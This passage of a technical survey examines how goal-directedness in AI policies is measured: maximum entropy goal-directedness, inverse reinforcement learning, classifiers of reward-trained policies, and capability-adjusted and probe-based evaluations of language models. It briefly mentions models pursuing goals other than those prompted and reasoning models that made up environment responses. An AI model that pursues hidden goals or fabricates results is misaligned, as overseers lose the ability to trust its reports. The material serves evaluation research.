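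## The objection that a flexible reward can explain any behaviour

A sceptic could accept that procedure and still reject its result, even with perfect training and unlimited data. Unknown-utility MEG is a maximum over a class of rewards, so enlarging the class can never lower it. If the class is large enough, it contains a reward that fits the policy exactly, however aimless the policy is, so a high score shows only that the policy isn't random.

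### The trivial fit

The proof is short. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, set $\beta=1$, and use the reward

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

At the last step there is no future, so the soft value of each state is

$$V_n(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)=\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\log1=0$$

At the preceding step, the future soft value is zero, so the same calculation gives zero again, as it does at every earlier step. Since every soft value is zero, $Q_t(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the soft-optimal policy is $\exp(\log\pi(a\mid s))=\pi(a\mid s)$.

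The predicting policy is therefore the studied policy itself. On average no forecast beats the true probabilities, so no predictor of any kind could score higher. The score is

$$n\log|A|-H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of the studied policy. (If the policy never takes some action, the logarithm is minus infinity, but a large negative reward gets as close to this score as one likes.) A network with random weights that always happens to press the same button gets the maximum.

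*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a more general version for discounted rewards. For any choice of soft values, exactly one reward produces them and makes $\pi$ soft-optimal. If the soft values are zero everywhere, that reward is $\log\pi$, which is also what AIRL's discriminator converges to when it is unrestricted.

Testing on new runs exposes a reward that has memorised the training runs, but it doesn't rule out the reward $\log\pi$, which predicts new runs just as well as old ones.

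The formula also weakens the evidence from CliffWorld, where the unknown-utility score fell as the policies became more random. More random actions mean a higher $H(\pi)$, so a reward flexible enough to fit anything would have produced a similar decline. A better test would have included policies that were predictable but had no goal.

### When the next state gives the action away

MacDermott and colleagues themselves point out that a flexible reward can trivially fit any behaviour. To guard against this, they measure goal-directedness with respect to variables that exclude the system's actions, such as the states of a Markov decision process.

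A reward is less flexible if it depends only on the state and not on the action. In a grid with 40 squares and four actions, a policy has three free probabilities per square, or 120 in all. A reward on squares and actions has 160 numbers, which is more than enough to match them. A reward on squares alone has 40, so it can't match most policies exactly.

Suppose a robot circles clockwise round a block of four squares, starting equally often from each. A reward for being on the block predicts that the robot will stay there. It can't predict the direction, because any reward that favoured clockwise moves from one corner would favour anticlockwise moves from the opposite corner. Two of the four moves keep the robot on the block, and this tie limits the score to $\log2\approx0.69$ nats per step, half the maximum.

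If the state also includes the direction of the last move, as it would if the robot had a velocity sensor, the reward can be high for arriving at the top right corner *while moving right*, and for the equivalent at the other corners. This reward predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly and achieves the full 1.39 nats per step. It still depends only on the state, but the state now shows which action the robot just took and where.

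The same thing happens with any policy if the next state always reveals the previous state and action. The reward for arriving in a state can then be the log-probability of the action that led there. A tree is the simplest case, because each node has only one way in. Consider a policy that makes two moves:

- at the root, it goes left with probability 0.9;
- at the left node, it goes left with probability 0.2;
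- at the right node, it goes left with probability 0.5.

The four end points are also states, because the reward for the second move is received on arrival. Let the reward for arriving at the left node be $\log0.9$ and at the right node $\log0.1$. The rewards at the end points are $\log0.2$ and $\log0.8$ below the left node, and $\log0.5$ each below the right node. With $\beta=1$, the value of continuing is $\log(0.2+0.8)=0$ from the left node and $\log(0.5+0.5)=0$ from the right node. The predicted probability of going left at the root is then $\exp(\log0.9+0)=0.9$, and the other two predictions are 0.2 and 0.5.

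The fit is exact. The policy's entropy is

$$0.325+0.9\times0.500+0.1\times0.693\approx0.845$$

where the three terms come from the root, the left node and the right node. The score is $2\log2-0.845\approx0.54$ nats. The three probabilities were arbitrary, and nothing in the example assumed a goal.

Rewarding only the final outcome wouldn't prevent this. The four paths have probabilities 0.18, 0.72, 0.05 and 0.05. Setting the reward at each end point to the logarithm of its path's probability gives the same predictions, because only one path leads to each end point.

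Many of the networks people want to measure are close to this case. Agents that play video games often receive the last few frames together, so each observation contains most of the previous one, and the change between frames often shows which button the agent pressed. In simulated bodies, a joint's velocity partly reflects the force the policy has just applied.

The objection applies to language models. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat text generation as a decision process in which the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old text with the token added. A language model gives each possible token a number called a logit and samples tokens with probability proportional to the exponentials of their logits. This is a soft-optimal policy with the logits as soft values. Rafailov and colleagues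 conclude that a language model is always soft-optimal for some reward, though they note that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

They use the result to analyse a training method, and *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds another training method on it. The result is a problem for measuring goal-directedness, however, because it applies equally to a model with random weights. MacDermott and colleagues accept that scoring a language model with respect to its own text "would not be very insightful".

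### Whether the goal is in the eye of the beholder

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard take the objection further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that a behavioural score only describes how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it, and that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will find some.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples modify the mouse problem. In one, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting it, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This is the weakest of their arguments. They acknowledge in a footnote that MEG is zero in this case, but object that zero is also the highest score available. Zero is the right score because the goal doesn't help predict what the mouse does.

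Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If there is only one piece in the grid and eating it always ends the hunger, these goals predict the same actions and get the same MEG. Separating them requires changing the environment, for instance by adding a second piece of cheese.

Another example has two mice that move at the same time and respond to each other. Working out what each should do is then a problem in game theory, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG avoids this if the second mouse's policy is fixed, because that mouse is then part of the environment, but the first mouse's score then applies only to that opponent.

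Rajcic and Søgaard tested a different approach, which looks for goals inside the network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks with artificial data. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different weights can implement the same goal.

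It is hard to learn anything from raw weights, though, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. The result doesn't count against MEG, which doesn't use the weights. If anything, it favours studying behaviour, since running the networks on some data from each task would probably have been enough to tell them apart.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers apply them in appropriate settings and state the assumptions openly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly defends measures like MEG on the grounds that they make the interpretation explicit and relative to the candidate goals. Whether this defence is good enough depends on how much the score changes with the choice of candidate goals.

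### Choosing coarser variables

The most direct reply to the trivial fit is to let the reward depend on less. In the tree, the reward could depend only on where the policy ends up on a line, so that left-then-right and right-then-left finish in the same place. The three final positions have probabilities 0.18, 0.77 and 0.05. The best predictor matches these, but it has to split the 0.77 evenly between the two routes to the middle. Its expected credit is

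$$0.18\log0.18+0.77\log0.385+0.05\log0.05\approx-1.19$$

and adding $2\log2\approx1.39$ gives a score of about 0.19 nats, down from 0.54. The same calculation for other choices gives the following scores, all for the same policy:

| What the reward may depend on | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| The whole path | 0.54 |
| The first move | 0.37 |
| The final position | 0.19 |
| The second move | 0.15 |
| The final position, as a linear function | 0.02 |

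MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy's decisions can affect a variable only through certain others, the policy scores at least as high for those others as for the variable itself. This is why the whole path comes first. It also means that a language model that acts only by writing text is at least as goal-directed towards the text as towards anything the text brings about. To learn something from the score, one should pick variables further downstream, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a customer buys the product. For a model that follows instructions, the reward should also depend on the instruction, because an outcome that counts as success under one instruction may count as failure under another.

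If the set of candidate rewards is too narrow, the score can miss the real goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to reach a goal square in a grid containing a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, where the key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up 67% of the time. A reward for the goal square alone would predict an even split between the paths. If the choice of path is a single decision, a reward that included the key would score about 0.06 nats higher. The difference is small, but a researcher who didn't think to include the key would miss it.

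### Limiting the reward network

Another reply is to keep the variables but restrict the reward function, as in the last row of the table. A linear reward can be highest at the left or the right but can't peak in the middle, where this policy usually ends up, so the score falls almost to zero.

In the CliffWorld experiments, the reward network was large enough to represent any assignment of rewards to the 40 squares, so only excluding actions from its input prevented a trivial fit. For images, a small network would restrict which rewards could be fitted, but it could rule out plausible goals and leave strange ones. Whether the mouse has eaten the cheese may be difficult to compute from pixels, whereas an arbitrary preference for brighter screens is easy to compute.

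The same caution applies to the plan to let the reward depend on the studied network's hidden states. Hidden states can retain information about recent observations and actions, so even a fairly simple reward could again fit the behaviour trivially.

### Penalising complicated rewards

The reward $\log\pi$ is as complicated as the policy it describes, while a real goal is often much simpler. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the game of go. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the goal-based description, "it wants to win at the game of go", is short.

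Their method compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a reward and usually takes the best action for it, with some probability of error. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, which Bayes' rule updates from the observed actions. Within each explanation, a description $\ell$ bits long gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves the weight.

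Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version in a gridworld with four coloured balloons. The device responded to its last move and the type of cell in front of it, and the agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory in nats, so lower numbers mean better predictions:

| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
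| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a slow route, 66 steps | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results are sensible. Even the slow route, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, counts as the behaviour of an agent. The wall-follower counts as a device, although someone might describe it as having the goal of avoiding walls. But the agent could have only one of four goals, so the experiment didn't test whether a complexity penalty can control a flexible reward.

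Orseau and colleagues identify one theoretical difficulty themselves. If the prior also penalises computing time, it penalises a device for its computations but not an agent for its planning. If every device can also be represented as an agent, "everything may look like an agent". They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the agent's reward, to $2^{-2\ell}$, but this correction is chosen by hand.

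Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. They show that simplicity can't identify the right split, because some absurd splits are among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Neither split is much more complicated than the policy itself, and no split that reproduces the policy can be much simpler than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

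This argument is weaker against MEG than against IRL on humans, because MEG fixes the planner in advance as soft value iteration. That rules out the planner that ignores the reward, and any penalty would apply only to the reward. If the reward can depend on actions, it could still be 1 for whatever the policy does, but the penalty would now count against that reward, since the goal of winning at go is far shorter to describe.

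A penalty alone still doesn't rule out the trivial reward. In the tree example, 100 runs provide 54 nats of evidence against random guessing. Describing the three probabilities precisely enough for 100 runs takes roughly $\tfrac12\log100\approx2.3$ nats each, or about 7 nats in total, far less than the evidence. The evidence also grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the penalty grows only logarithmically. Orseau and colleagues' approach is effective because it compares the reward with a device. A device with the same three probabilities predicts the tree policy equally well and has the same penalty, so the reward has no advantage over it. MEG compares the reward only with random guessing, which is a much weaker baseline.

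### Comparing with arbitrary policies

A simpler check, which follows from the definition of MEG, is to run the same search on arbitrary policies with the same entropy as the studied policy and see whether they score lower.

If the reward can depend on the whole path, every two-move policy with an entropy of 0.845 scores 0.54, and the check exposes the trivial fit immediately. If it can depend only on the final position, the scores differ. Suppose one swaps left and right at the left node of the tree, so that the policy continues left with probability 0.8. The entropy is unchanged, but the policy now ends up at the far left 72% of the time, and its score is

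$$2\log2+0.72\log0.72+0.23\log0.115+0.05\log0.05\approx0.50$$

The original policy's 0.19 is therefore unimpressive, since swapping two labels would have more than doubled it.

For a large network, one could create such policies by shuffling the action labels differently in each state, by a fixed random rule. Shuffling preserves the entropy in each state but changes which states the policy visits, so one would also have to adjust the shuffled policy's randomness until its total entropy matched the original's. Each comparison requires a full run of the scoring procedure, so more than a handful would take a lot of compute.

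The check is also easy to pass. A policy that follows walls is much more orderly than a shuffled one, and a reward for being next to a wall may predict it fairly well. Passing the check shows that the network's behaviour has some structure that the reward class can describe. Showing that a goal describes this structure better than a habit does still requires comparing the goal with a device.

With these precautions, the score is still useful, but only when reported with the choices behind it. For example, it would be informative to report that, over 1,000 steps of a given game, the best reward found that depends only on the player's position predicts the actions 300 nats better than chance, while the same search finds 40 nats for shuffled policies. Others could repeat the measurement or use it to compare two versions of the network. Researchers should make these choices before measuring,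 since the tree policy's score ranged from 0.02 to 0.54 depending on them.

The objection is much weaker against known-utility MEG, because the reward is fixed before anyone looks at the behaviour and only $\beta$ can be adjusted. A developer who suspects a particular goal can write it down as a reward and test it, without training a neural network to find a reward that fits the behaviour better.

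## Measuring goal-directedness without recovering a reward

The learned-reward score is problematic largely because the reward takes a lot of computation to find and can fit almost any behavior. Some researchers therefore measure something easier that doesn't require a learned reward. One method compares the studied policy with policies from known sources. Two others, both for language models, start from a goal the researcher sets. One measures how fully the model uses its abilities toward that goal, and the other measures whether the model's actions match the information in its internal activations.

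### Counting rewards instead of choosing one

Every policy is optimal for some reward, but some policies are optimal for many more rewards than others. An early blog post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, turned this observation into a definition, which Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera developed in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They use three ways of producing a policy:

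- **Random policies:** pick an action at random in each state.
- **Random rewards:** draw a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it.
- **Sparse rewards:** do the same, but leave most or some of the transitions with a reward at or near zero.

Sparsity stands in for simplicity, since a goal that concerns only a few transitions takes less to specify. The score is a ratio of two probabilities, for example

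$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policies})}$$

Suppose a mouse has two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays where it is or moves to the other room. There are four deterministic policies, so picking an action for each room at random produces each policy with probability 0.25. Now suppose each of the four transitions has a random reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward in the long run. If staying in A gives the highest average reward, the mouse should settle there, and likewise for B. If the average reward of the two moves is higher than the reward for staying in either room, the mouse should keep switching.

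We can find the probability of the last case by rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 and letting $u$ be the average reward of the two moves. Both rooms have rewards below $u$ with probability $u^2$. The average of $u^2$ is the variance of $u$ plus its squared mean, $\tfrac1{24}+\tfrac14=\tfrac7{24}\approx0.292$. The remaining probability is split equally between the two rooms.

| Policy | Random rewards | Random policies | Score |
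|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 0.354 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| Settle in B | 0.354 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| Keep switching | 0.292 | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last policy is optimal only if the two rooms give exactly the same reward, which has probability zero, so it scores zero even though a reward that fits it exists. The ratio therefore has an advantage over taking a maximum over rewards. Each column of probabilities adds up to one, so some policies can score above 1 only if others score below 1. With unknown-utility MEG, by contrast, enlarging the class of rewards can raise every policy's score at once.

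### The odds formula

Listing the policies is easy for two rooms and impossible for most other environments. With 10 states and four actions there are already $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, about a million. Xu and Rivera avoid the list by training a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies from two sources, label each policy with its source, and train the classifier to output the probability $p$ that a policy came from the first. Bayes' rule gives

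$$p=\frac{\tfrac12P(\pi\mid\text{random rewards})}{\tfrac12P(\pi\mid\text{random rewards})+\tfrac12P(\pi\mid\text{random policies})}$$

The halves cancel. The expression for $1-p$ has the same denominator, with the random-policy term on top, so dividing one by the other leaves

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policies})}=G(\pi)$$

For the mouse that settles in A, $p=0.354/(0.354+0.25)\approx0.586$, and the odds are $0.586/0.414\approx1.42$, as in the table. A classifier needs only examples of policies, so nobody has to compute their probabilities.

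The formula is exact for a perfect classifier, but the odds are very sensitive when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. An output of 0.99 gives a score of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. Xu and Rivera suggest comparing sources that are harder to tell apart. For instance, the ratio of sparse rewards to random policies equals the ratio of sparse to dense random rewards times the ratio of dense random rewards to random policies, and a separate classifier can estimate each factor. The ratio of sparse to dense is also useful by itself as a measure of how simple the goal is.

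### Small random environments

The first experiment used 10,000 random decision processes, each with 10 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Actions were deterministic, and in every state at least one action left the agent where it was. For half of the processes, Xu and Rivera solved for the optimal policy under a random sparse reward, and for the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to tell the optimal policies from the random ones.

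The most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put, followed by the number of other states reachable from those it visits, and then the time it takes to enter a loop. Policies from the reward-based source stayed put in fewer states and could reach more of the others. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did hardly better than logistic regression.

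In earlier theoretical work, Alexander Turner and colleagues had linked these features to optimal policies that seek power, meaning that they keep many outcomes reachable. Xu and Rivera take the match as evidence that their score is connected to goal-directedness. The match is fairly weak evidence, because they trained the classifier to recognise optimal policies, and Turner's results already describe the features optimal policies tend to have in such environments.

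The results also depend heavily on the environment. When Xu and Rivera made the transitions random, drew 10,000 rewards and solved for the optimal policies, the most common policy appeared at most three times. The optimal policies looked like policies drawn uniformly at random, and making the rewards sparser didn't change this. In such an environment, the ratio is close to 1 for almost any policy, however goal-directed. Even in the structured environments, their classifiers failed to distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones.

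### Taxi

The second experiment used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards, which covered 1% of the states, and 50 on dense ones. Each policy came from a *Q-table*, which lists the learned value of every action in every state, after 10,000 episodes of training. They then trained an ensemble of 40 graph neural networks, whose structure follows the connections between the states, to tell the two groups apart.

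With enough training, the classifiers could identify a policy's source. Their loss on held-out policies fell below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%, though the ensemble also admitted classifiers with a loss of up to 0.6. Xu and Rivera gave the classifiers only the policies, not the Q-tables, because values learned from sparse rewards were much smaller and would have revealed the source.

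They next tested whether the classifiers had learned anything about goals, by rating policies from outside the training data. The results were mostly discouraging:

- Taxi's normal reward is fairly sparse: +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and −1 for any other step. Policies trained on it nevertheless looked to the classifiers like products of dense rewards. Xu and Rivera's explanation is that a delivery happens once and ends the episode, whereas a policy can return to a randomly rewarded state again and again.
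- For another test, they took those policies and, in about half of the states where the taxi stayed put, replaced the action with one that moved it. The classifiers attributed the altered policies to dense random rewards even more strongly than the originals.
- They also changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings hardly moved.
- Finally, they swapped the actions in pairs throughout the policy, so that a taxi that had turned north now turned south, and one that had tried to pick up a passenger now tried to drop one off. The ratings stayed the same.

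The last test is the most damaging. A taxi that drives the wrong way everywhere isn't pursuing whatever the original pursued, and probably isn't pursuing anything. The swap preserves whether the taxi stays put, and Xu and Rivera conclude that this is roughly what the classifiers were measuring. They call the generalisation tests inconclusive and add that nobody has a reliable ground truth to test against.

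The length of training is another problem. In an earlier version of the experiment, the reference policies each had 1,000 episodes of training, and the sparse rewards applied only to terminal states. Agents trained on the normal Taxi reward got high ratings at first, but their ratings fell after about 10,000 episodes. This suggests that the reference policies need about as much training as the policy being rated. In the later version, the ratings stayed near zero however long the agents had trained, which Xu and Rivera take as a sign that reference policies with less training are good enough. This is not very reassuring, because a rating can stay constant without measuring anything.

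If reference policies do need comparable training, training a hundred of them would take a hundred times as much compute as training the studied network. But the same classifier can then rate any number of policies in that environment with almost no extra compute, whereas deep IRL has to learn a new reward for each one.

### When states never repeat

The earlier work also tried CartPole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The state consists of continuous positions and speeds, so the cart almost never returns to exactly the same state. If every state gets its own independent reward, a policy can't learn to return to the rewarded ones. Sparse and dense random rewards are then both effectively noise, so the classifier has no difference to detect.

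Dividing the positions and speeds into bins would make states repeat, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of quantities. For a policy that takes images as input, one would instead need to sample rewards that treat similar states alike, perhaps by using neural networks with random weights as reward functions. The score would then depend on which networks one sampled from. MEG has the same problem with the choice of reward class, although here the choice would affect an average over rewards rather than a maximum.

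The classifier's input also doesn't scale. In Taxi, it was the policy's action in each of the 500 states. Such a list is impossible for a policy that takes images or text, so the classifier needs a different input there.

### Sparse losses in a language model

For language models, Xu and Rivera used internal activations. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a training loss that covered either every token of the answer (dense) or only one or ten randomly chosen tokens (sparse). A classifier learned to distinguish models trained with the dense loss from those trained with the sparse loss by their activations.

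The researchers also tested the classifier on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated models trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then all tokens. Its accuracy for the dense loss was above 70%. In a further tentative test, the classifier labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between whole answers, as sparse about 66% of the time.

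The classifier clearly learned something that carries over between datasets, but it is doubtful that this is goal-directedness. Both losses train the model to predict given text. Scoring one token instead of all tokens makes each update noisier without giving the model a simpler goal, so the activations may only reflect how the model was fine-tuned. Xu and Rivera raise a similar worry, and they didn't test whether the classifier carries over to other models.

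### How fully a model uses its abilities

A different approach to language models starts with a goal that is already known. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

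where $R_\pi$ is the model's return on the task, $R_0$ is the return from random actions, and $R_c$ is the best return possible for an agent with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well.

This definition separates effort from skill, which MEG doesn't. Suppose two mice both reach the cheese 80% of the time. The first always follows its sense of smell, which is wrong 20% of the time. The second has a perfect sense of smell but wanders off 20% of the time. To an observer who sees only where the cheese is, both have an expected reward of 0.6 and a MEG of 0.19 nats. Under the new definition, the first mouse scores $0.6/0.6=1$ and the second scores $0.6/1=0.6$.

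The difficulty is finding $R_c$. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that break down into parts, test the model on each part separately, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it did in the separate tests. In their simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The simulation then adds errors from that test to the true heights, picks the two blocks with the largest estimated heights, and records the height of the tower, 10,000 times in all.

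When there are four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If a model could measure blocks well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers averaged 16.2 cm, its score would be $(16.2-15)/(16.8-15)=1.2/1.8\approx0.67$.

The other three tasks involve two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model is given the heights and only has to state the best arrangement. In another, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones and 20% of the environment's responses include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines everything, including measuring the heights. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. They left out reasoning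 models, which frequently made up the environment's responses.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height. The model wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but built a suboptimal pair of towers without taking them.

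Longer conversations don't seem to explain most of the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the parts one at a time in a single conversation than when they did the full task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but a large shortfall remained. The ranking of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the models and not only the tasks.

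The method has two main weaknesses. First, if a model also makes less than a full effort on the separate parts, the estimate of its capability is too low and its score is too high. Second, a low score shows only that the model isn't fully pursuing the goal in its prompt, and the reason could be that it pursues some other goal very well. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either goal would lead it to take fewer measurements.

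### Comparing actions with internal maps

A model can also fail because it represents its situation incorrectly. Raghu Arghal and colleagues address this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study in which a useless key distracted GPT-OSS-20B. They combine behavioural tests with *probes*, small classifiers used to predict information from a model's internal activations.

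The behavioural part compares the model's moves with the shortest route to a goal square, in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

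For the internal part, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from activations recorded before the model began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70 to 75% of the time, and a linear one only 39%. The resulting maps were blurry but placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then computed the best moves on these maps. On average, 82.5% of the model's actions were optimal on the maps, including 57.9% of the actions that were mistakes in the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

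That reading is plausible but far from certain. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of the actions were optimal in the real grid, so the decoded maps account for the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid does. An inaccurate map will also make some mistakes look optimal by chance, since moving the goal by a square or two can change which moves are best. A fairer test would compare the 57.9% with the figure for maps with the same amount of random error.

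The probes also found evidence of plans. A decoder predicted the next action correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from those recorded before. For long sequences, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, predicting all of the first five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. To check, the researchers copied the model's activations on one grid into its run on another grid with a different best move. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers always did. This is consistent with a map spread over many layers, but it doesn't show that the model uses the map the probe reads to choose its moves.

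### What the reward was for

| Method | Goal | Evidence | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG with a learned reward | Unknown | Actions | A simulator in which to train new policies |
| Xu and Rivera | Unknown | The whole policy, or activations | A simulator and many reference policies; for the language model, fine-tuned examples |
| Everitt and colleagues | Given in the prompt | Performance on a task and its parts | An environment to run the tasks in, but no training |
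| Arghal and colleagues | Given in the prompt | Actions and activations | An environment with known best moves, and access to the activations |

The two methods for language models take much less compute than deep IRL. One corrects for limited skill and the other for mistaken beliefs about the situation, both of which MEG ignores. Both methods rely on assuming the goal, which is reasonable for measuring how reliably a model carries out instructions, but neither would discover that a model was pursuing something else. Researchers can test for a specific alternative goal, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does for reward itself, but they have to think of that goal first.

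Only Xu and Rivera's method shares MEG's aim of scoring a policy whose goal is unknown. However, its score doesn't identify the goal. If a policy that heads for the cheese gets odds of 9 to 1 in favour of random rewards over random policies, a policy that heads away from it would get the same odds, as long as both were equally common among the reward-trained policies. A learned reward is at least a hypothesis about the goal, which one can examine or use to train a policy in a changed environment.

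Leaving out the reward also removes a way to check the measurement. Researchers can test a learned reward by how well it predicts new runs, but a classifier's accuracy on held-out policies shows only that it can tell their sources apart. The Taxi classifiers were accurate on held-out policies but apparently measured how often the taxi stood still. Xu and Rivera discovered this only because they thought of the right policies to scramble.

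## Whether training finds the best-fitting reward

Testing a learned reward on new runs shows how good it is, but not whether training missed a better one. If training stops early or gets stuck, the score will be too low. A low score can therefore mean either that training failed or that the policy is barely goal-directed.

### One easy search and one hard one

For a fixed reward, the search over $\beta$ can't get stuck. To see why, write $W_t$ for $\beta$ times the soft value. The soft value recursion then becomes

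$$W_t(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\big(\beta\,r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a]\big)$$

At the last step, the exponents are straight lines in $\beta$, so the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is convex (it curves upwards). Averaging convex functions and then taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials again preserves convexity, so $W_t$ is convex at every earlier step. The score is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$ minus the average of $W_1$ over starting states, plus a constant. A straight line minus a convex function is concave, so any peak that gradient ascent finds is the highest one.

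The same argument works for a search over the reward itself, if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the search adjusts the weights. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves this for discounted rewards. A reward that gives each square of a grid its own number is a special case of such a weighted sum.

The argument fails for a neural network because its output isn't linear in its weights. Take a network with two weights, whose reward is $w_1w_2$ for getting the cheese and $-w_1w_2$ for missing it, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. For the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, the best product is $\log2\approx0.69$. Setting both weights to 0.83 or both to −0.83 achieves this. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are zero, so the reward and the score are zero too. The score is therefore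 not concave in the weights, because a concave function can't be lower between two maxima than it is at them.

In this example, a small nudge restarts the search, but from other starting points it doesn't help. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,z)$ for input $z$. Suppose the reward comes from one ReLU, $\max(0,x-2)$, where $x$ is +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. It outputs zero in both cases, even after any small change to its weights. The gradient is therefore zero, so training never changes the weights, and the mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0 instead of 0.69. A network with hundreds of units is unlikely to fail this completely, but it can still settle on a mediocre reward.

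### The CliffWorld results

The only published MEG scores for a learned reward that can be checked against a known one come from MacDermott and colleagues' CliffWorld experiments. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind blows the agent towards the cliff with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

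One experiment widened the goal from one square to four, along the top row and the back column, and scored an optimal policy for each version (all scores are in nats):

| Length of goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
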